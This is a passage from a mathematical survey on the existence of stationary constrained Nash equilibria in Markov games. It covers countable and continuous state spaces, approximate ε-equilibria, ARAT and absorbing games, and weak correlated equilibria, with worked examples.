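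The product xy in this expression is typical. The sum of the gaps is not convex in general, so an algorithm can get stuck at a local minimum that is not an equilibrium. If player 2's constraints do not depend on player 1's policy, the problem is a non-convex quadratic program, and there are methods that find a global minimum of such programs.

### Games with independent states

Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues consider games in which each player has its own state and its own Markov chain. A player's actions affect only its own transitions, but rewards and costs depend on everyone's states and actions. In their example, mobile phones transmit to a common base station and interfere with each other's signals. Each phone's state is the quality of its radio channel, which it can influence by changing the direction of its antenna. It chooses its transmission power to send as much information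 as possible, subject to a limit on its average power.

They prove that a stationary constrained Nash equilibrium exists for long-run averages under three assumptions:

- Under every stationary policy, each player's own chain has a single recurrent class, possibly with transient states.
- Each player has one policy that keeps all its costs below their thresholds by a fixed margin, whatever the others do.
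- Players see only their own states and actions, and do not observe their realised costs.

The second assumption is the stronger form of the Slater condition because it requires one policy to work against all opponents. The fixed margin adds no further restriction in a finite game.

The third assumption keeps each player's decision problem small. Because player i cannot see the others' states, it faces only their long-run average behaviour and needs to track only its own state. If it could observe its costs, it might infer the others' states and adapt to them. The equilibrium therefore withstands deviations that use a player's whole private history, but not necessarily deviations based on information about the other players.

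Treating the other players as a long-run average also requires that the chains not move in fixed cycles. Suppose two players each alternate between a busy and a quiet state, and both start out busy. They are busy at the same time half of the time, but multiplying the long-run shares of time that each is busy gives a quarter. The usual definition of an ergodic chain excludes such cycles.

Independent states make the existence proof much simpler. Since no other player affects player i's transitions, the long-run shares of time that player i can achieve form a fixed convex set. Player i's reward and costs are linear in these shares when the other players' shares are fixed. The Markov game is then equivalent to a one-shot game in which each player chooses its shares of time. Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues note that the existence theorems of Debreu and of Arrow and Debreu apply to this game,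 since the Slater condition provides the necessary continuity.

Singh and Hemachandra apply their duality-gap method to these games and again obtain a quadratic program when there are two players and neither player's constraints depend on the other's policy. In 2012, they knew of no such characterisation for constrained Markov games in general.

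## From finite to infinite state spaces, 2006 to 2024

Altman and Shwartz's theorem covers only games with finitely many states, because its proof needs a compact set of measures and the set it uses is not compact otherwise. Later work extended the theorem, under mild conditions, to countable state spaces, such as the possible lengths of a queue with no upper limit. With a continuum of states, such as prices in an interval, the theorem is false in general, and the existence results for constrained games assume extra structure.

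### How weight escapes to infinity

Kakutani's theorem has an infinite-dimensional version, due to Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg, but it still requires a compact convex domain. The set of all probability distributions over the states 1, 2, 3, … is convex but not compact. If a distribution puts all its weight on state m and m grows, the weight on any given state tends to zero, so the limit is not a distribution. Without compactness, a continuous map may have no fixed point. For example, the map that moves each state's weight to the next state is continuous, but it changes every distribution, because an unchanged one would have no weight on state 1, hence none on state 2, and so on.

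The finite proof kept the weight of each state s at or above (1 − γ)η(s), where η is the starting distribution, so that every measure determined a policy. But these lower bounds add up to only 1 − γ, so the remaining weight γ can still move to ever higher states.

Weight cannot drift off like this when the game is actually played, provided the action sets are compact and the transition probabilities vary continuously with the actions. The starting state lies in some finite set with probability close to 1. From the states in that set, the next state lies in some larger finite set with probability close to 1, whatever the players do. Repeating this for T steps gives a finite set that contains nearly all the play up to step T, and all later steps together have weight γᵀ. The occupation measures that strategies can produce therefore all have nearly all their weight on the same finite set, which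 is not true of arbitrary distributions. The existence proofs use this in different ways.

### Approximation by finite games

In 2006 Jorge Alvarez-Mena and Onésimo Hernández-Lerma started with a finite state space and compact action sets, such as an interval of transmission powers. A player's policy assigns to each state a probability measure on a compact set. The set of these measures is still compact when convergence is defined as convergence of the average of every bounded continuous function. The proof for finite games therefore still works, with the Fan–Glicksberg theorem in place of Kakutani's.

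For countably many states, they solved a sequence of finite games and took a limit of the equilibria. They required bounded rewards and costs. As Jaśkiewicz and Nowak restate it, the main condition requires growing finite sets Z₁, Z₂, … that together cover the state space. The probability of jumping from a state in Zₘ to a state outside Zₘ₊₁ must tend to zero as m grows, uniformly over the states in Zₘ and the actions. The discounted costs in the finite games then converge to those in the original game.

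Queues were among the applications. If a queue gains at most one job per step, we can let Zₘ contain all lengths up to m. The process can then move from Zₘ only to states in Zₘ₊₁ in one step.

The condition holds whenever the action sets are compact and the transition probabilities are continuous in the actions, although Jaśkiewicz and Nowak say it looks restrictive. This is because we can choose the sets Zₘ to suit the game. Given Zₘ, some finite set contains the next state with probability at least 1 − 1/m from every state in Zₘ and under every action. We can take Zₘ₊₁ to be that set together with Zₘ and the first state not yet covered.

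However, a fixed choice of sets can fail, and this caused an error in a later paper by Zhang and colleagues. They claimed that every transition law satisfies the condition with Zₘ = {1, …, m}, and derived existence for all countable games with bounded costs from this. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak refute the claim with a process that always moves from x to x + 2, so it jumps from m to m + 2, outside {1, …, m + 1}. The sets {1, …, 2m} would have worked for this process, so the flaw is in the choice of sets, and the conclusion is true.

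Zhang and colleagues' main theorem allows unbounded costs, such as waiting costs that grow with the length of a queue. Let w(s) ≥ 1 be a bound on the size of all rewards and costs in state s. The theorem requires the expected value of w² to grow by a factor of at most b² per step, with γb² < 1, so that discounting outweighs the growth. It also requires w to exceed any given number in all but finitely many states.

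Both requirements exclude ordinary models. A modeller may be able to bound the expected length of a queue but not its expected square, and then a cost proportional to the length is not covered. Since w must be unbounded, the growth condition restricts the transitions even in games with bounded costs.

### A compact domain for best replies

Jaśkiewicz and Nowak construct a suitable domain directly instead of using finite approximations. They begin with bounded rewards and costs and a starting distribution that gives every state positive probability.

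Their construction uses correlated strategies, in which a single lottery picks the actions of all the players together. The players then act like one decision-maker, so the theory of constrained Markov decision processes applies, and the joint occupation measures form a compact convex set. The set would not be convex if the players randomised independently. For example, if two players are both always "on" in one profile and both always "off" in another, the average of the two occupation measures puts half its weight on each of these joint actions, which independent randomisation cannot produce.

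Each joint measure determines the share of time that player i spends on each pair of a state and one of its own actions. The set Mᵢ of these marginal measures is compact and convex because it is a projection of a compact convex set. It also contains all of player i's best replies to stationary policies, since such a reply and the others' policies together form a special case of a correlated strategy. The best-reply map therefore sends M₁ × … × Mₙ into itself.

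From here the argument follows the finite proof, because convergence of the measures still makes the policies converge in each state. The best-reply map has a closed graph and therefore a fixed point. In the resulting equilibrium, each player's measure determines its own policy, which the player carries out independently of the others.

### Unbounded costs and uniform integrability

With unbounded costs, the expected cost can be discontinuous in the policy because very unlikely events can have very large costs. Suppose a player picks a number m and then, with probability 1/m, reaches a state where the cost is m, and otherwise incurs no cost. The expected cost is 1 for every m. As m grows, the probability of reaching a costly state tends to zero, and under the limiting policy the player never reaches one, so the expected cost is 0.

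Uniform integrability rules this out. With w(s) again bounding all rewards and costs in state s, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak require that

- the expected discounted sum of w from step k onwards tends to zero as k grows, and
- at each step t, the part of the expected value of w(sₜ) that comes from states with w(sₜ) ≥ k tends to zero as k grows.

Both limits must be uniform over all the players' strategies. A queue that gains at most one job per step meets these requirements if the cost is proportional to its length and its expected starting length is finite, because after t steps the queue is at most t jobs longer than at the start.

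A more familiar condition requires the expected value of w to grow by at most a factor δ per step, with δγ < 1. It implies uniform integrability if the expected value of w also varies continuously with the actions and is finite at the start. The converse is false, as one of Jaśkiewicz and Nowak's examples illustrates. In it, a counter rises by 1 each step until a player stops or the process ends by chance. Each step before stopping costs at most 1, and stopping at n incurs a final cost of up to n + 1.

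The natural bound is w = 1 while the counter runs and w = n + 1 after a stop at n. This bound can jump from 1 to n + 1 in one step, so no finite δ works. Setting w = n while the counter runs gives δ = 2, so γ must be below 1/2. Adding a large enough constant to this second w makes the condition hold for any given γ, but the modeller has to find that constant. Uniform integrability holds with the natural w for every γ, at least when the counter's starting value has a geometric distribution, as in the example.

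The proof for unbounded costs approximates the game by games that the bounded theorem covers. The mth game differs from the original in three ways:

- It cuts off rewards and costs at √m and −√m.
- It takes a weight of 1/m from the original starting distribution and spreads it over the states that this distribution misses.
- It changes each threshold κ to (1 − 1/m)κ + 1/√m, so that the Slater condition still holds for large m.

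The cut-off has to grow, but not too fast. Changing the starting distribution shifts a total weight of at most 2/m, so with costs cut off at √m, the expected cost changes by at most 2/√m, which tends to zero. With a cut-off of m, the same calculation would give a bound of 2, which does not shrink as m grows.

Each modified game has a stationary equilibrium, and some sequence of these equilibria converges in every state. Uniform integrability makes the modified rewards and costs converge to the original ones, uniformly over stationary policies. The limit is then an equilibrium of the original game, by the closed-graph argument from the finite case. The Slater condition is therefore still the only real restriction on the constraints when there are countably many states. The other assumptions concern continuity and the size of rewards and costs.

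### Why a continuum of states is different

When the state space is uncountable, no starting distribution can give every state positive probability. The usual remedy is to fix a reference distribution λ and assume that every transition law has a density with respect to it. If a set of states has probability zero under λ, the game then has probability zero of entering it after the first step, so two policies that differ only on such a set count as the same.

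A harder problem is that policies no longer converge state by state. Suppose the state is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and each of two players chooses left or right. Divide the interval into 2m equal pieces, and let both players choose left on the odd-numbered pieces and right on the even-numbered ones. As m grows, each player's policy converges, in the averaged sense that keeps the set of policies compact, to choosing left or right with equal probability in every state. The players always choose the same action for every m, but under the limit policies they randomize independently and match only half the time. If a mismatch costs 1, the expected cost is 0 for every m and 1/2 at the limit.

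The closed-graph argument fails when costs can jump in this way. This failure does not by itself rule out an equilibrium, but Yehuda Levy and Andrew McLennan constructed a discounted game without constraints that has no stationary Nash equilibrium. Its rewards are bounded and its transition densities vary continuously with the actions. Its state space must be uncountable, because these conditions guarantee a stationary equilibrium when there are countably many states.

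The difference between independent and coordinated play helps explain how this is possible. One can approximate a game with a continuum of states by games that treat all the states in a small region alike. These approximating games behave like countable ones and have stationary equilibria. As the regions shrink, the players' joint behaviour may converge only to a correlated strategy, as in the left-right example. Independent policies with the same individual probabilities can then give different rewards from the correlated strategy, so they need not be an equilibrium. Levy and McLennan's game has no stationary equilibrium in independent policies.

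In *On Approximate and Weak Correlated Equilibria in Constrained Discounted Stochastic Games*, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2022) point out that a simple adaptation of the example covers constrained games. One such adaptation gives each player a constraint with a threshold above the highest possible cost. Every policy then satisfies the constraint strictly, so the Slater condition holds and no deviation is ruled out.

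A constrained equilibrium only has to withstand deviations from a single starting distribution, whereas Levy and McLennan's result concerns profiles that are equilibria from every starting state. Suppose that a stationary constrained equilibrium exists when λ is the starting distribution. Because the constraints never bind, each player has a policy that is a best reply from every state. A policy that is optimal on average over the starting states must then be optimal from almost every one of them.

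The exceptional states have λ-probability zero, so the game can start in them but almost surely never enters them later. If the players switch in each of these states to an equilibrium of the one-shot game whose payoffs include the value of later play, they have a stationary equilibrium from every state, which contradicts Levy and McLennan's result. The Slater condition therefore does not guarantee a stationary constrained equilibrium with a continuum of states, even if everything is bounded and continuous in the actions.

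### Additive rewards and transitions

Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau proved existence on general state spaces for discounted games with additive rewards and additive transitions, known as ARAT games. With two players, the condition says that

- each reward and cost is the sum of a function of the state and player 1's action and a function of the state and player 2's action, and
- the probability density of the next state is also such a sum, q₁ + q₂, where both terms are non-negative.

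In the transition condition, the probabilities must sum to 1 for every pair of actions, so the total contributed by q₁ cannot depend on player 1's action, and likewise for q₂ and player 2. The game therefore moves as if a lottery, with odds that depend only on the current state, picked one player, and that player's action alone determined the next state. Games in which a single player controls the transitions satisfy this half of the condition.

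Requiring costs to be additive rules out many of the interactions that motivate constrained games. For example, if two users share a radio channel and a cost of 1 arises only when both transmit, the cost is not additive. If it were, the cost when both transmit plus the cost when neither does would equal the sum of the costs in the two cases where only one does. Here the first sum is 1 and the second is 0. The mismatch cost in the left-right example is not additive either, by the same test.

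If rewards and costs are additive, their expected values depend only on how often each player takes each of its own actions in each state, not on whether the players' choices are correlated. In the left-right example, a cost of 1 for each player who chooses left has an expected value of 1, both along the sequence and at the limit.

Any joint occupation measure, even one that only a correlated strategy can produce, yields a policy for each player based on that player's own share of time on each action. If the players use these policies independently, the distribution of the next state does not change, because transitions are additive and depend only on the players' separate contributions. The independent policies therefore produce the same weights on states and the same shares for each player. So correlation adds nothing to the set of shares a player can achieve, and this set is compact and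 convex.

When the starting distribution gives positive probability to every set of states with positive λ-probability, each measure in this set also determines a single policy, apart from differences on sets of λ-probability zero. The fixed-point map first converts the players' measures into policies, which is a continuous operation, and then assigns to those policies the measures that are best replies. The best replies again form a convex set, and the Fan–Glicksberg theorem gives a fixed point. The policies at this fixed point are an equilibrium even against deviations that use the whole history.

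For other starting distributions, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau mix in λ with weight 1/(n + 1), loosen the thresholds by an amount proportional to 1/(n + 1), and let n grow. They write out the proof for two players, and the same methods work for any finite number of players.

Without constraints, some games on general state spaces other than ARAT games are also known to have stationary equilibria. In 2017, for example, Wei He and Yeneng Sun found a broader condition on the transitions that guarantees one. The usual proofs rely on dynamic programming, which in general cannot be used with constraints on expected totals, so these results do not automatically extend to constrained games.

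### Games that end: total expected reward

Some games have no natural discount factor but eventually stop, such as a search that lasts until someone finds the target. Players then care about their total expected reward until the end. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2023), in *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games*, extended the existence theory to such games. They knew of no earlier general existence theorem for this criterion, even for games with countably many states and no constraints.

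A game is absorbing if it has a set of states that it never leaves once entered and in which all rewards and costs are zero, and if the expected time to reach this set is finite under every strategy, including correlated ones. These expected times then have a common upper bound. If they did not, there would be a strategy k with an expected time of at least 2ᵏ for each k = 0, 1, 2, …. Choosing strategy k with probability 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ at the start would then give an infinite expected time, because each k would contribute at least 1/2.

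A common bound is still not enough. Suppose a single player starts at level 0 and earns 1 at every step until the game ends. At level n it can climb or settle. If it climbs, it reaches level n + 1 with probability 1/2, and otherwise the game ends. If it settles, the game lasts exactly 2ⁿ more steps.

A player who plans to settle at level n earns 2 − 1/2ⁿ on average up to and including that level. The player reaches level n with probability 1/2ⁿ and then earns another 2ⁿ, which adds 1 to the expected earnings. The total is 3 − 1/2ⁿ, so settling later is always better, but a player who never settles earns only 2. Randomising does not help because it only averages these values. The player has no optimal policy, so this one-player game has no equilibrium, even though its expected length never exceeds 3.

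The trouble is that a plan to settle at a high level has a tiny chance of lasting an enormous time. A uniformly absorbing game excludes this. The expected number of steps after step n must tend to zero as n grows, at the same rate for all strategies. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau prove that, under their other assumptions, the set of occupation measures is compact exactly when the game is uniformly absorbing. (These measures count expected visits before the end, so their total is the expected length of the game instead of 1.)

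The existence theorem assumes that the game is uniformly absorbing from both its own starting distribution and λ, that rewards and costs are bounded, and that the Slater condition holds even against opponents who use memory. It also assumes that rewards, costs and transitions are continuous in the players' independent policies, which excludes jumps like the one in the left-right example. This continuity holds automatically if the state space is countable or the game is ARAT. Under these conditions, a stationary constrained equilibrium exists, and it remains an equilibrium even when deviations can depend on history.

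Discounted games are a special case of uniformly absorbing games. We can add a final state with no rewards or costs and let the game move there with probability 1 − γ after every step. The probability that the game is still running after t steps is then γᵗ under every strategy, so the game is uniformly absorbing. Its total expected reward equals the original discounted reward, up to the constant factor 1 − γ. The theorem therefore covers both the discounted ARAT games and the countable games with bounded rewards and costs.

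The table shows when these theorems guarantee a stationary constrained equilibrium. All rows assume the Slater condition, and all but the first assume continuity in the actions.

| States | Actions | Criterion | Further conditions | Stationary equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | Finite | Discounted or long-run average | For averages, a single recurrent class | Exists |
| Countable | Compact | Discounted | Uniformly integrable rewards and costs | Exists |
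| General | Compact | Discounted | Bounded rewards and costs, transition densities | May not exist |
| General | Compact | Discounted | As in the row above, plus the ARAT condition | Exists |
| Countable, or general with the ARAT condition | Compact | Total expected reward | Bounded rewards and costs, transition densities, uniformly absorbing | Exists |

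## Approximate equilibria: what epsilon means and what exists

A constrained Markov game with a continuum of states may have no stationary equilibrium, even if the Slater condition holds. Under mild conditions, it still has a stationary ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0, provided that the definition of ε-equilibrium allows small constraint violations. Definitions differ on this, which affects which games have approximate equilibria and whether those equilibria lead to an exact one as ε shrinks.

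### Two definitions

In their 2022 paper on approximate equilibria, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak define two notions. For a given ε > 0, a profile π is an ε-equilibrium if

- Cᵢᵏ(π) ≤ κᵢᵏ for every player i and every constraint k, and
- no policy in Fᵢ(π₋ᵢ) raises player i's reward by more than ε.

An approximate equilibrium relaxes the first condition by replacing κᵢᵏ with κᵢᵏ + ε and leaves the second unchanged. Every ε-equilibrium is therefore an approximate equilibrium for the same ε. In both definitions, Fᵢ(π₋ᵢ) contains only policies that meet the original thresholds. Players in an approximate equilibrium may therefore exceed their thresholds by up to ε, but the second condition still applies only to deviations that stay within them.

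In the pq game, both players earn 3 − p − q + 3pq and share the constraint pq ≤ 1/2. The pair (0.70, 0.70) has an expected cost of pq = 0.49, so player 1 can raise p to 1/1.4 ≈ 0.714 without breaking the constraint. Its reward rises by 3q − 1 = 1.1 per unit of p, so it gains about 0.016. Player 2 can gain the same amount by raising q instead, so the pair is an ε-equilibrium for ε = 0.016.

At (0.72, 0.72), the expected cost is about 0.518, which exceeds the bound by 0.018. To restore feasibility on its own, player 1 would have to cut p to about 0.694, which would lower its payoff by 0.03. No feasible deviation is profitable, so the pair is an approximate equilibrium for ε = 0.02, but it is not an ε-equilibrium for any ε. Both players earn about 3.115, more than the 3.086 they get from the best feasible pair.

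The second pair is an exact equilibrium of the game with the bound 0.5184. In general, if we loosen every threshold of a game by ε, any exact equilibrium of the loosened game is an approximate equilibrium of the original. It exceeds the original thresholds by at most ε, and no deviation that meets those thresholds is profitable, because it also meets the looser ones.

Terminology varies between papers. Jordan and Kamgarpour's "constrained ε-approximate Nash equilibrium" requires exact feasibility, so it is an ε-equilibrium in the terms used here. Alatur and colleagues also require exact feasibility. Asadi and colleagues use one ε for both deviation gains and constraint violations, but they study a different question, the constrained existence problem.

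Jordan and Kamgarpour test whether a profile is an ε-equilibrium by computing its Nash gap, the largest gain any player can make by a feasible deviation. This requires solving one constrained problem per player with the others' strategies fixed. In a finite constrained Markov game with stationary policies, each of these problems is a linear program, so a proposed profile is easy to check even if finding an ε-equilibrium is hard.

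### Units and multiplicative tolerances

A single ε bounds both gains in reward and violations in cost, although the two may have different units. If the rewards in the pq game are in euros, restating them in cents turns the gain of 0.016 at (0.70, 0.70) into 1.6 and leaves the costs unchanged. Separate tolerances, ε for gains and δ for violations, avoid this problem. A theorem that holds for every positive ε also covers separate tolerances, since one can apply it with the smaller of the two. The choice does matter for a computed profile with a reported error of, say, 0.01.

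A multiplicative tolerance limits gains as a proportion of the reward. Duguet, Harks and colleagues (2026), in *Branch-and-Cut for Computing Approximate Equilibria of Mixed-Integer Generalized Nash Games*, combine it with an additive one. When rewards are non-negative, their condition is

uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ)/αᵢ − βᵢ for every feasible yᵢ,

where each player has its own factor αᵢ ≥ 1 and its own allowance βᵢ ≥ 0. The profile itself must be exactly feasible, so αᵢ = 1 and βᵢ = ε give the ε-equilibrium again.

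In the games Duguet and colleagues study, players choose some quantities in whole numbers, as when a power company decides which plants to switch on. The strategy sets are then not convex, so the classical existence theorems do not apply, and many realistic energy markets have no exact equilibrium. They therefore also ask how small one player's factor can be, with the other tolerances fixed, if an equilibrium is still to exist. They add that real participants in such markets rarely solve their own problems to optimality.

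A multiplicative tolerance depends on where zero is on the reward scale, but not on the unit of reward. At (0.70, 0.70) in the pq game, each player earns 3.07 and could earn about 3.086, so a factor of 1.006 is enough. Subtracting 2 from every reward changes no one's incentives, but the rewards become 1.07 and about 1.086, so the factor has to be about 1.015. If we subtract 3, the best feasible reward is positive against some strategies and negative against others. Duguet and colleagues note that the multiplicative definition does not make sense in that case.

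Their paper also cites research on markets that relaxes the constraints instead, for example by letting supply and demand differ slightly. For constrained Markov games with a continuum of states, the general existence theorem relaxes both the constraints and optimality.

### The approximation theorem

Jaśkiewicz and Nowak prove that a discounted constrained game has a stationary approximate equilibrium for every ε > 0 if

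- each player's action set is compact, and rewards and costs are bounded and continuous in the joint action
- the next state has a probability density with respect to a fixed reference distribution, and this density varies continuously with the joint action
- whatever stationary policies the others use, each player has a response that meets its constraints.

The state space can be almost anything, including an interval. The proof replaces the game with one that has countably many states, solves that game with slightly looser thresholds, and converts the solution into one for the original game.

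The first step is to sort the states into cells. Each state has several functions of the joint action, which give the rewards, the costs and the density of the next state. For any d > 0, there is a countable list of such functions for which every state's functions are within d of some entry. Each state goes into the cell of the first such entry. States that are far apart can share a cell if they have similar rewards, costs and transitions. In the simplified game, every state in a cell has the rewards, costs and transitions of the cell's entry.

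The second step bounds the error. Let e be the largest difference that the simplification can make to any player's discounted reward or cost, under any policies and from any state, and let b bound the size of all rewards and costs. One step of play gives

e ≤ (1 − γ)d + γbd + γe.

The first term is the error in the current reward or cost. The second comes from the transitions, which differ by at most d in total and lead to states whose values are at most b in size. The last term is the error from later steps. Solving for e gives

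e ≤ d(1 − γ + bγ)/(1 − γ).

With b = 1 and γ = 0.9, the error is at most 10d. The proof requires the error to be below ε/2, so for ε = 0.1 the cells must be fine enough that d is below 0.005.

The third step treats each cell as a single state and loosens every threshold by ε/2. By assumption, each player has a response with a cost of at most κ in the original game. The same response has a cost strictly less than κ + ε/2 in the simplified game, so the Slater condition holds there automatically.

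However, such a response may treat states in the same cell differently, which is impossible in the countable game, where each cell is a single state. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak show that some other response has the same reward and costs but treats those states alike. One such response averages the action probabilities over the states in a cell, weighted by how likely each state is at that step. This preserves the reward and costs because rewards, costs and transitions do not vary within a cell. The weights may change over time, so the new response may depend on the step number even if the original was stationary. The argument still holds because an equilibrium of the countable game withstands deviations that use the whole history.

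The countable-state theorem of Jaśkiewicz and Nowak now provides a stationary equilibrium of the loosened game. In the original game, the players follow the equilibrium policy for whichever cell the state is in. Each cost is at most κ + ε/2 in the simplified game, and hence at most κ + ε in the original one. A deviation that costs at most κ in the original game costs at most κ + ε/2 in the simplified one, so it is feasible in the loosened game and brings no gain there. The simplification changes the player's reward by at most ε/2, both with and without the deviation, so the deviation gains at most ε in the original game.

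As Jaśkiewicz and Nowak point out, the theorem does not assume the Slater condition. It requires only a response with costs at or below the thresholds, because those costs are strictly below the loosened thresholds.

Without constraints, the same construction gives stationary policies that are an ε-equilibrium from every starting state. Levy and McLennan's game has stationary ε-equilibria for every positive ε but no exact stationary equilibrium.

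The theorem extends to games with unbounded costs under the usual growth condition: a function w(s) bounds the rewards and costs in each state s, and its expected value grows by at most a factor β > 1 per step, with γβ < 1. Dividing the rewards and costs in state s by w(s), and reweighting the transitions to match, gives an equivalent game with bounded rewards and costs and discount factor γβ. The reweighted transition probabilities may sum to less than 1, so an added absorbing state with no rewards or costs receives the remaining probability. The method also requires that w have a finite expected value at the start and that the reweighted transitions be continuous in the actions.

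### Can the constraints hold exactly?

Policies that are constant on each cell need not satisfy the original constraints exactly, and Jaśkiewicz and Nowak call the existence of ε-equilibria an open issue. No general answer seems to have appeared in print since. In 2023, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau proved that exact equilibria, and therefore ε-equilibria, exist on some general state spaces, but they assumed the Slater condition and continuity in the players' independent policies.

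An ε-equilibrium need not exist under the weaker hypotheses of the approximation theorem, as a variant of the xy game shows. Player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, both between 0 and 1. Player 1 earns x and must keep xy ≤ 0, as before. Player 2 now earns y and must keep y ≤ x. Choosing 0 is always feasible for each player.

Every feasible profile has y = 0, because a positive y would force x to be positive too, making xy positive. Player 1 may therefore choose any number, and can gain 1 − x by moving to 1. Player 2 can gain x by raising y to x, which its own constraint allows. The two gains add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more, and the game has no ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1/2.

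Both numbers can again be the probabilities of choosing "on", so this is a finite game with bounds on expected costs. It becomes a discounted Markov game if the players choose once and then move to a final state with no rewards or costs. Only the first step matters, so policies with memory do not help. The discounted gains add up to 1 − γ, so no ε-equilibrium exists for any ε below (1 − γ)/2.

By the theorem, approximate equilibria do exist here. For example, x = y = 0.1 exceeds player 1's bound by 0.01 and meets player 2's bound. Player 1's only exactly feasible reply is 0, which would leave it 0.1 worse off, and player 2 cannot raise y further, so the pair is an approximate equilibrium for ε = 0.01.

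The answer changes if the Slater condition holds with a uniform margin, so that each player always has a policy with slack at least some fixed ζ > 0. If e again bounds the error of the simplification and e < ζ/2, we can tighten each threshold in the simplified game from κ to κ − e instead of loosening it. Each player still has a strictly feasible response, since a policy with slack ζ in the original game costs at most κ − ζ + e in the simplified one, which is below κ − e. The countable theorem then gives an equilibrium of the tightened game, and its costs in the original game are at most κ.

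It remains to check the deviations. One that is feasible in the original game may cost up to κ + e in the simplified game, which is 2e too much. Mix its occupation measure with that of a policy with slack ζ, giving the latter a weight of 2e/ζ. The mixture costs at most

(1 − 2e/ζ)(κ + e) + (2e/ζ)(κ − ζ + e) = κ − e,

so it is feasible in the tightened game and brings no gain there. The mixing changes the reward by at most 2b · 2e/ζ, and moving between the two games adds at most 2e. No feasible deviation in the original game therefore gains more than 2e + 4be/ζ, which we can make as small as we like by refining the cells. With b = 1, ζ = 0.1 and e = 0.001, the limit is 0.042.

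This argument gives exactly feasible stationary ε-equilibria for every ε > 0. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak show that the ordinary Slater condition implies a uniform margin in two-player games, in games with countably many states, and in ARAT games. The argument does not cover games with three or more players and a continuum of states in which there is some slack against every profile but no positive lower bound on that slack.

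### When approximate equilibria converge to exact ones

In a game with finitely many states and actions that satisfies the Slater condition, approximate equilibria lead to exact ones. Let π(1), π(2), … be stationary approximate equilibria with tolerances ε₁, ε₂, … that tend to zero. The set of stationary profiles is compact, so some subsequence converges to a profile π. Discounted costs are continuous in stationary policies, and each cost at π(m) is at most κ + εₘ, so π is feasible.

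Suppose player i had a feasible deviation from π that gained g > 0. Mixing in a little of a policy that is strictly feasible against π₋ᵢ gives a deviation that meets every constraint strictly and still gains at least g/2. For large enough m in the subsequence, this deviation is also feasible against π₋ᵢ(m) and gains at least g/4. That contradicts the definition of π(m) once εₘ is below g/4, so π is an exact equilibrium. The argument covers ε-equilibria too, since they are a special case.

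Different subsequences may lead to different equilibria, and the argument does not bound how small ε must be before a profile is close to one. In the original xy game, where player 2 earns y(2x − 1), a threshold of k = 0.0001 satisfies the Slater condition and makes (1/2, 0.0002) the only equilibrium. At (0, 0.01), player 1 can gain 0.01 by raising x to k/y = 0.01, and player 2 can gain 0.01 by lowering y to 0. The pair is therefore an ε-equilibrium for ε = 0.01, although player 1's strategy is 1/2 away from its equilibrium value. For any k, the pair (0, √k) is an ε-equilibrium for ε = √k, so a small ε can still be large compared with the slack in the constraints.

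At threshold 0, the Slater condition fails, and approximate equilibria can converge to points that are not equilibria. The pair (0, ε) is an ε-equilibrium, because player 1's only feasible choice is 0 and player 2 can gain only ε. The pair (1/2, 2ε) is an exact equilibrium for threshold ε, and therefore an approximate equilibrium for threshold 0. As ε tends to zero, these pairs converge to (0, 0) and (1/2, 0). In both limits y = 0, so player 1 can choose 1, gaining 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second.

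This game has no exact equilibrium. An algorithm's steadily falling error is therefore not evidence that an equilibrium exists, unless something like the Slater condition holds.

### Weak correlated equilibria

With a continuum of states, the Slater condition is not enough for convergence, because the players' policies can alternate ever more finely from state to state. In the limit, the policies give only a weak correlated equilibrium, a concept that Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial introduced for one-shot games in 1978.

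The players use a correlated strategy, in which one lottery picks everyone's actions, and each player decides before the draw whether to accept the lottery. A player who accepts must carry out the action the lottery picks. A player who declines chooses its own policy, while the others still draw their actions from the same lottery with that player's part left out. In Jaśkiewicz and Nowak's version for constrained games, the lottery is a weak correlated equilibrium if it meets every player's constraints and no player can gain by declining and choosing a policy that meets that player's own constraints.

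Robert Aumann's more familiar correlated equilibrium is more demanding, because each player learns its own recommended action before deciding whether to follow it. Suppose a lottery in rock-paper-scissors tells both players to show the same randomly chosen sign, so every round is a tie. A player who opts out before learning its sign still breaks even on average, because the opponent shows each sign a third of the time. The lottery is therefore a weak correlated equilibrium. It is not an equilibrium in Aumann's sense, because a player told to show rock knows that the opponent will also show rock, and can win with paper.

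The weak version imposes a weaker test, so it can support outcomes that Aumann's cannot. Moulin and Vial constructed a two-player game in which the weak version gives both players strictly higher payoffs than any correlated equilibrium of Aumann's kind. The weak version also requires more commitment, because the players need a common lottery and some way to bind themselves to its result.

An extension of the left-right example shows how such a lottery arises as a limit. At each step, the state is a new random number between 0 and 1, and each of two players chooses left, right or safe. Safe earns 0.7 whatever the other player does. Left and right earn 1 if the other player makes the same choice and 0 otherwise. The cost is 1 if one player chooses left and the other right, and 0 otherwise. The expected discounted cost must be at most 0.4. Either player can bring it to zero by always choosing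 safe, so the Slater condition holds.

Both players alternate between left and right on 2m equal pieces of the interval, as in the original example. Both earn 1, the highest possible reward, and never incur the cost, so these policies are an exact equilibrium for every m. As m grows, each player's separate policy again converges to an even chance of left or right. If the players randomize independently in this way, the expected cost is 1/2, which violates the constraint. Each player also earns only 1/2, and either could earn 0.7 by playing safe.

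The joint behaviour, however, converges to a lottery that picks "both left" or "both right" with equal probability in every state. The players earn 1, and the cost never occurs. A player who declines the lottery faces an opponent who chooses left half the time, so it can earn at most 0.7. The limit is therefore a weak correlated equilibrium, even though the separate policies in it are not a Nash equilibrium.

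Jaśkiewicz and Nowak prove their existence theorem the same way. It states that a stationary weak correlated equilibrium exists if the first two conditions of the approximation theorem hold and the Slater condition holds with a uniform margin. They take approximate equilibria with tolerances tending to zero and write each one as a joint distribution over actions in every state. The set of these correlated strategies is compact, so a subsequence converges to one of them. The group as a whole acts like a single decision-maker, so rewards and costs are continuous along the subsequence and the limit is feasible.

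To see that no player gains by declining the limiting lottery, fix a feasible policy for player i. Along the subsequence of approximate equilibria, the policy's rewards and costs against the other players converge to its rewards and costs against their part of the limit. If the policy meets the constraints strictly in the limit, it is therefore feasible from some point on in the subsequence. From then on, player i gains at most an amount that tends to zero by switching to it, so the player gains nothing by switching in the limit.

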